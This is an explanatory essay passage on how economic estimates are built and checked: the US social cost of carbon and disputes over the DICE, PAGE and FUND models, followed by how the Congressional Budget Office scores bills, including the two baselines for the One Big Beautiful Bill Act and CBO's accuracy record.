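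Researchers have tried to estimate the damage curve from past weather and growth instead of assuming it, as in the *Nature* study that its authors retracted in 2025. They still have to extend the curve to temperatures that no modern economy has experienced.

### The official US values

US federal agencies have used estimates of the social cost of greenhouse gases since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). Agencies use the estimates to value the benefit of rules that cut emissions. If a rule prevents 10 million tonnes of emissions a year, the annual benefit is $210 million at $21 per tonne and $1.9 billion at $190 per tonne.

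| Period | Central value per tonne | Main choices behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $21 | average of three models, 3 percent discount rate |
| From 2013 | about $42 for emissions in 2020 | newer versions of the same models, same rate |
| 2017–20 | about $1 to $7 | damage inside the United States only, 7 and 3 percent |
| 2021 | $51 | the earlier method again, adjusted for inflation |
| 2023 | $190 | new climate and damage estimates, 2 percent |

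The figures are in dollars of different years, which explains part of the rise, including most of the step from $42 to $51.

The three models behind the first value were DICE, PAGE and FUND. With the same models, the 2010 estimate was $5 at a 5 percent rate and $35 at 2.5 percent. With the rate held roughly constant at 2.5 percent, the estimate for emissions in 2020 rose from $76 in 2021 to $120 in 2023. New climate and damage estimates therefore raised it by more than half, and lowering the rate to 2 percent accounts for the rest of the increase.

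In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group that had produced most of the values. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reports that a White House memo in May revoked the $190 value and barred agencies from putting a price on climate damage unless a statute plainly required it. Argus Media quotes the memo's prediction that such cases would be "few to none". In those cases agencies were to do the minimum and count only damage inside the United States. The EPA (Environmental Protection Agency) also announced that it was revisiting the Biden administration's value.

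The memo *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) repeats the executive order's complaint that the calculation has "logical deficiencies" and a poor basis in empirical science. It also argues that the uncertainties are too great. They are large, but leaving climate damage out of the total has the same effect as pricing it at zero, and uncertainty about whether a tonne does $42 or $190 of damage is not a reason to think it does none. Counting only domestic damage is a value judgement about whose losses matter, which better models would not settle. A later administration could withdraw the memo without asking Congress, much as this one withdrew the $190 estimate.

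### The dispute over FUND

FUND, developed by Richard Tol and David Anthoff, was one of the three models behind the $21 estimate. In *Climate damages in the FUND model*, Ackerman and Munitz (2011) added software switches that turned individual features on and off to see how much each of 15 kinds of damage contributed to the model's damage estimate.

The journal version, Ackerman and Munitz (2012), reports that FUND projected a net benefit to agriculture from climate change and a slightly larger loss from everything else. Most of the benefit came from plants growing faster in air with more carbon dioxide. A total like this is very sensitive to changes in either part. For example, if farming gains 10 and everything else loses 12, the net loss is 2. If the farming gain is a fifth smaller, at 8, the net loss doubles to 4.

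Ackerman and Munitz also said that one equation for agriculture could divide by a number close to zero. FUND handles uncertainty by drawing some of its inputs at random thousands of times and averaging the results. Suppose a formula contains 1/*x*, and the computer draws *x* from a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of 1. About one draw in 200 lands within 0.01 of zero, making the result more than 100 times as large as at the mean. A few such draws can dominate the average.

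Anthoff and Tol rejected the criticism in a comment in the same journal, and the argument became bitter. In *The Tol controversy*, Ackerman says that Tol wrote to employers and publishers accusing him of libel, and lists economists who signed a statement in his support, including Nordhaus. After a further critique in 2016, Tol replied in *Debating climate economics* that the concerns were not new, repeated old mistakes, and pointed to strengths of FUND. But he ended by describing some improvements to the model that the critique had prompted.

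Anyone who has the code and the range of the inputs can easily check whether a line can divide by almost zero. Measuring how much that division changed a published average requires rerunning the model with the same random draws. Neither side could tell from reading the program whether crops will gain as much from carbon dioxide as FUND assumed, which is a question for agronomists.

### Pindyck's criticism and a defence

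The MIT economist Robert Pindyck argued in 2013 that climate-economy models are close to useless for deciding policy. Modellers can choose the discount rate more or less freely, and it has a huge effect on the results. The damage curve has almost no basis in theory or data. The models also provide very little information about the possibility of a climate catastrophe, which may be the best reason to cut emissions. Pindyck later added that the models create an illusion of knowledge and precision, and proposed asking experts how likely they think extreme outcomes are.

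John Weyant of Stanford has defended the models, arguing that their main strength is that they let people work out what different assumptions imply and how numerous factors interact. Energy modellers have an old slogan that they model for insights, not numbers.

If a regulator needs a number, though, insights aren't enough, and Pindyck is right that no check on the model can certify $51 or $190. But surveying experts makes the number harder to examine. Someone who doubts a DICE estimate can change the damage curve and see what happens, whereas the only way to examine an expert's estimate of $200 is to ask for the expert's reasons, which may also include a damage curve.

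### How the Congressional Budget Office scores a bill

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what proposed laws would do to the US federal budget. By law it must do this for nearly every bill that a full committee of either house approves, and CBO (2026) reports publishing 779 such estimates in 2025. These estimates, known as scores, are advisory, but Congress can use them to enforce its own budget rules.

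A score starts from the baseline, a ten-year projection of spending and revenue if current law stays as it is. Analysts then estimate spending and revenue with the bill in force, and the score is the difference. CBO (2025) describes this as the difference between two uncertain things, and gives examples of what goes into them:

- A 2023 railway safety bill would have paid for cleaning up spills of dangerous materials. CBO assumed about 80 spills a year at an average of $230,000 each, which comes to $18.4 million a year.
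- A 2020 bill would have given new members of the armed forces more time to decide whether to pay into an education benefit. CBO had little information on how they would use the time, and assumed that 75 percent would pay and 25 percent would not.
- A 2024 farm bill would have limited increases in food benefits to inflation. Officials re-evaluate the benefits every five years, and CBO's baseline expected the next two reviews to raise them. The limit therefore saves money only if those increases would really have happened.

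Anyone can check the multiplication of 80 by $230,000, but checking the 75 percent would require knowing how thousands of recruits would behave under a rule that didn't exist. The food benefit example is odder because the saving depends on a decision that officials would never make if the bill passed.

Most scores include changes in individual behaviour like these but leave out effects on the size of the economy (Lynch and Gravelle 2023, *Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget Process*). A score that includes those effects is called dynamic.

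### One law, two baselines

In July 2025 President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending act. The Washington Examiner's *CBO says 'big, beautiful bill' will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025) reports the Congressional Budget Office's two final scores for the next decade. CBO estimates that the act will add about $3.4 trillion to deficits compared with current law, but reduce them by $366 billion compared with "current policy".

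The two scores describe the same act. Many of the tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025. Measured against current law, extending them costs the government money, because taxes would otherwise have gone up. The current-policy baseline assumes that the cuts would have continued, so extending them costs nothing. This assumption accounts for the gap of nearly $3.8 trillion between the two scores. Similarly, a landlord who announces a rent increase from $1,000 to $1,200 and then cancels it loses $200 a month compared with the announced rent, but nothing compared with the current rent.

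Other documents support both figures. CBO (2025) also gives $3.4 trillion for the act as signed, without interest or wider economic effects. *CBO Confirms the Republicans' Big Ugly Law Explodes the Deficit*, published by Democrats on the House Budget Committee, includes a table showing a reduction of $380 billion for the part of the budget that excludes Social Security, although some press reports described the $366 billion as an increase. Swagel (2025) similarly estimated, in the letter *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance*, that the tax section of an earlier Senate draft would raise deficits by nearly $3.5 trillion on one baseline and lower them by $0.3 trillion on the other.

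The right baseline depends on the question. A family that wants to know whether its taxes will change next year should compare with current policy. Someone who wants to know how much more the government will borrow than if Congress had done nothing should compare with current law, which budget statutes also require CBO to use. The main argument against the current-policy baseline is that it can leave some costs out of every score. The official cost of the 2017 tax cuts was lower because most of them were temporary, and if extending them then counts as free, no score ever includes the cost of the later years. Supporters answer that CBO's baseline already assumes that many expiring spending programmes will continue, so taxes should get the same treatment. That is a fair complaint about consistency, but the government would borrow the same amount under either baseline.

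### Adding the effects on the economy

The White House argued that economic growth would more than pay for the act. Its Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) said in June 2025 that growth from the Senate version would help to reduce deficits by $2.1 to $2.3 trillion over a decade, the Washington Examiner reports. CBO later published a dynamic score. *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a group that campaigns for lower deficits, breaks that score down. For 2025 to 2034, the act costs $4.1 trillion including interest. Faster growth brings in $280 billion, but higher interest rates cost the government $405 billion, raising the total to $4.2 trillion. The $4.7 trillion in the title covers 2026 to 2035.

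In a working paper, CBO (2026) explains how it estimated the act's effects on the economy. In the short term, these come mainly from people spending extra money:

change in output = direct change in demand × demand multiplier

CBO assumes that households unable to borrow or save to even out their spending will spend all of any extra income within the year. It assumes that other households will spend 2 cents of each extra dollar of lifetime income. The multiplier then includes the effects of the money circulating and the central bank responding. CBO's central estimate of the multiplier over four quarters is 1.15, with a low estimate of 0.38 and a high estimate of 1.90.

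Suppose a one-off tax cut gives households $100 billion, and 30 percent of it goes to households of the first kind. They spend $30 billion and the others spend $1.4 billion. Multiplying the total of $31.4 billion by 1.15 gives $36 billion of extra output in the first year. The extra output is $12 billion with the low multiplier and $60 billion with the high one. If half of the money went to the first kind of household, the central figure would be $59 billion.

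Publishing the formula makes the arithmetic easy to check and shows readers where they might disagree, but it doesn't make the inputs more certain. Some of the choices are also hard to test. For 2027, 2028 and 2029, CBO blended its short-term model with a long-term one, giving the short-term model weights of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. These weights are reasonable for a gradual change from one model to the other, but it would be difficult to show that 0.75 was better than 0.65.

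### Why a score is hard to check even afterwards

The passage of time doesn't settle whether a score was right, because a score is the difference between two futures and only one of them happens. Similarly, no one can observe what the trainees would have earned without the course. Doug Elmendorf, then CBO's director, described the practical obstacles in a 2013 blog post, *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections*. Most of the bills that CBO scores never become law. Those that do are often amended after scoring, and their effects may be a small part of a large account.

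The exceptions are mostly laws that created something new with its own line in the accounts:

| Law or programme | CBO's estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare's drug benefit, to 2013 | $552 billion | $358 billion, 35 percent lower |
| Spending under the 2009 stimulus act, to 2012 | $519 billion | $555 billion, 7 percent higher |
| Emergency unemployment benefits, 2008–12 | $199 billion | $208 billion, 5 percent higher |
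| Sale of radio spectrum under a 1997 act | about $25 billion | about a third lower |
| Sale of radio spectrum under a 2005 act | about $25 billion | about 30 percent higher |

The largest error was on the drug benefit. CBO had assumed that drug spending would keep growing unusually fast, but patents on many medicines expired, patients switched to cheaper generics, and fewer people enrolled than expected. CBO chose these examples to answer a question from Congress, so they may not be typical. They also cover only what the government paid or received. The $555 billion figure is evidence that CBO predicted the stimulus payments quite well, but it doesn't measure how many jobs they saved.

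### CBO's record

CBO does publish regular reviews of its baseline, the half of a score that time can check. CBO (2026) compares its projections for 2025 with what happened, and CBO (2019) does the same for 2019. The table shows the size of the errors in projections made in the spring before each fiscal year began:

| | Average past error, as of 2025 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6 percent | 0.8 percent | 6 percent |
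| Spending | 3 percent | 0.1 percent | 2 percent |
| Deficit, as a share of GDP | 1.1 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.7 percent |

Errors are much larger in some years. Swagel (2024), in *The Accuracy of CBO's Recent Baseline Projections*, told Congress that the projection for 2023 had missed the deficit by 3.9 percent of GDP. CBO (2023) found that its spending projections were less accurate for the sixth and eleventh years than for the next year, and tended to be too high. Its projections of deficits and debt from 1984 to 2023 also tended to be too high.

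In the 2025 figures, CBO's projection was $334 billion too low for revenue and $121 billion too low for spending. These errors partly offset each other, so the projected deficit was off by only $214 billion. Checking the deficit alone would have made the projection look more accurate than it was.

A budget projection can also differ from the outcome without being mistaken, because policy may change. CBO must assume that tariffs stay as they are. Its January 2025 projection included $76 billion in customs duties, but the government collected $195 billion after the new administration raised tariffs. CBO counts the difference as an error because the effects of policy changes can be hard to separate from other effects. Excluding customs duties reduces the deficit error in the spring projection from 0.7 to 0.3 percent of GDP.

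None of this directly measures how accurate the scores are. When CBO reviews a past projection, it first adds the estimated effects of laws passed since, using the original scores, because the actual effects "cannot be identified in most cases". The total error it reports therefore combines errors in the scores with other errors, such as those about wages or share prices.

A bad baseline also doesn't always produce a bad score. Suppose a tax cut lowers revenue by 1 percent, and CBO projects revenue of $5 trillion when the true figure is $5.3 trillion. The baseline is wrong by $300 billion, but the score is $50 billion instead of $53 billion. An agency could also predict total revenue perfectly and still score a new tax break badly because it was far off about how many people would use it.

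### Rival scorers and open methods

Outside groups have criticised CBO's scores for erring in opposite directions. The Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, published a study of three large health reforms since the 1980s which found that CBO had substantially underestimated the savings from each. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, complains of laws that cost more than CBO predicted. It supports a bill that would make CBO compare the actual effects of major laws with its original estimates. This would be easy and useful for a new programme with its own accounts. For most other laws, CBO would have to estimate what would have happened without them, probably with the same kind of model that produced the score.

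CBO has made some of this checking easier for others. It posts the data behind its accuracy reviews online, where anyone can recalculate the average errors, and says it published the working paper on the 2025 act partly to get comments from researchers. Outside groups can change one assumption at a time. If two scorers disagree by a trillion dollars, a reader can use their published methods to find out whether the difference comes from the baseline, the multiplier or how much people are expected to work. Agreement between scorers is less informative, because many of them start from CBO's baseline and read the same research.

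A scorer whose forecast can later be checked against results risks being shown wrong. The CEA projected that the economy would grow by roughly 4 percent a year from 2025 to 2028. CRFB's *Trump CEA Projections Tracker*, updated in November 2026, puts actual growth at about 2.5 percent in fiscal year 2025 and 2.2 percent in 2026, which left the economy more than 2 percent smaller than the CEA had predicted. CRFB warns that this doesn't necessarily show the CEA was wrong about the act's effect, since tariffs and other factors also affected growth. The CEA could argue that growth would have been even lower without the act. But its claim that the act would reduce deficits depended on the projected growth, and actual growth fell short in the first two years.
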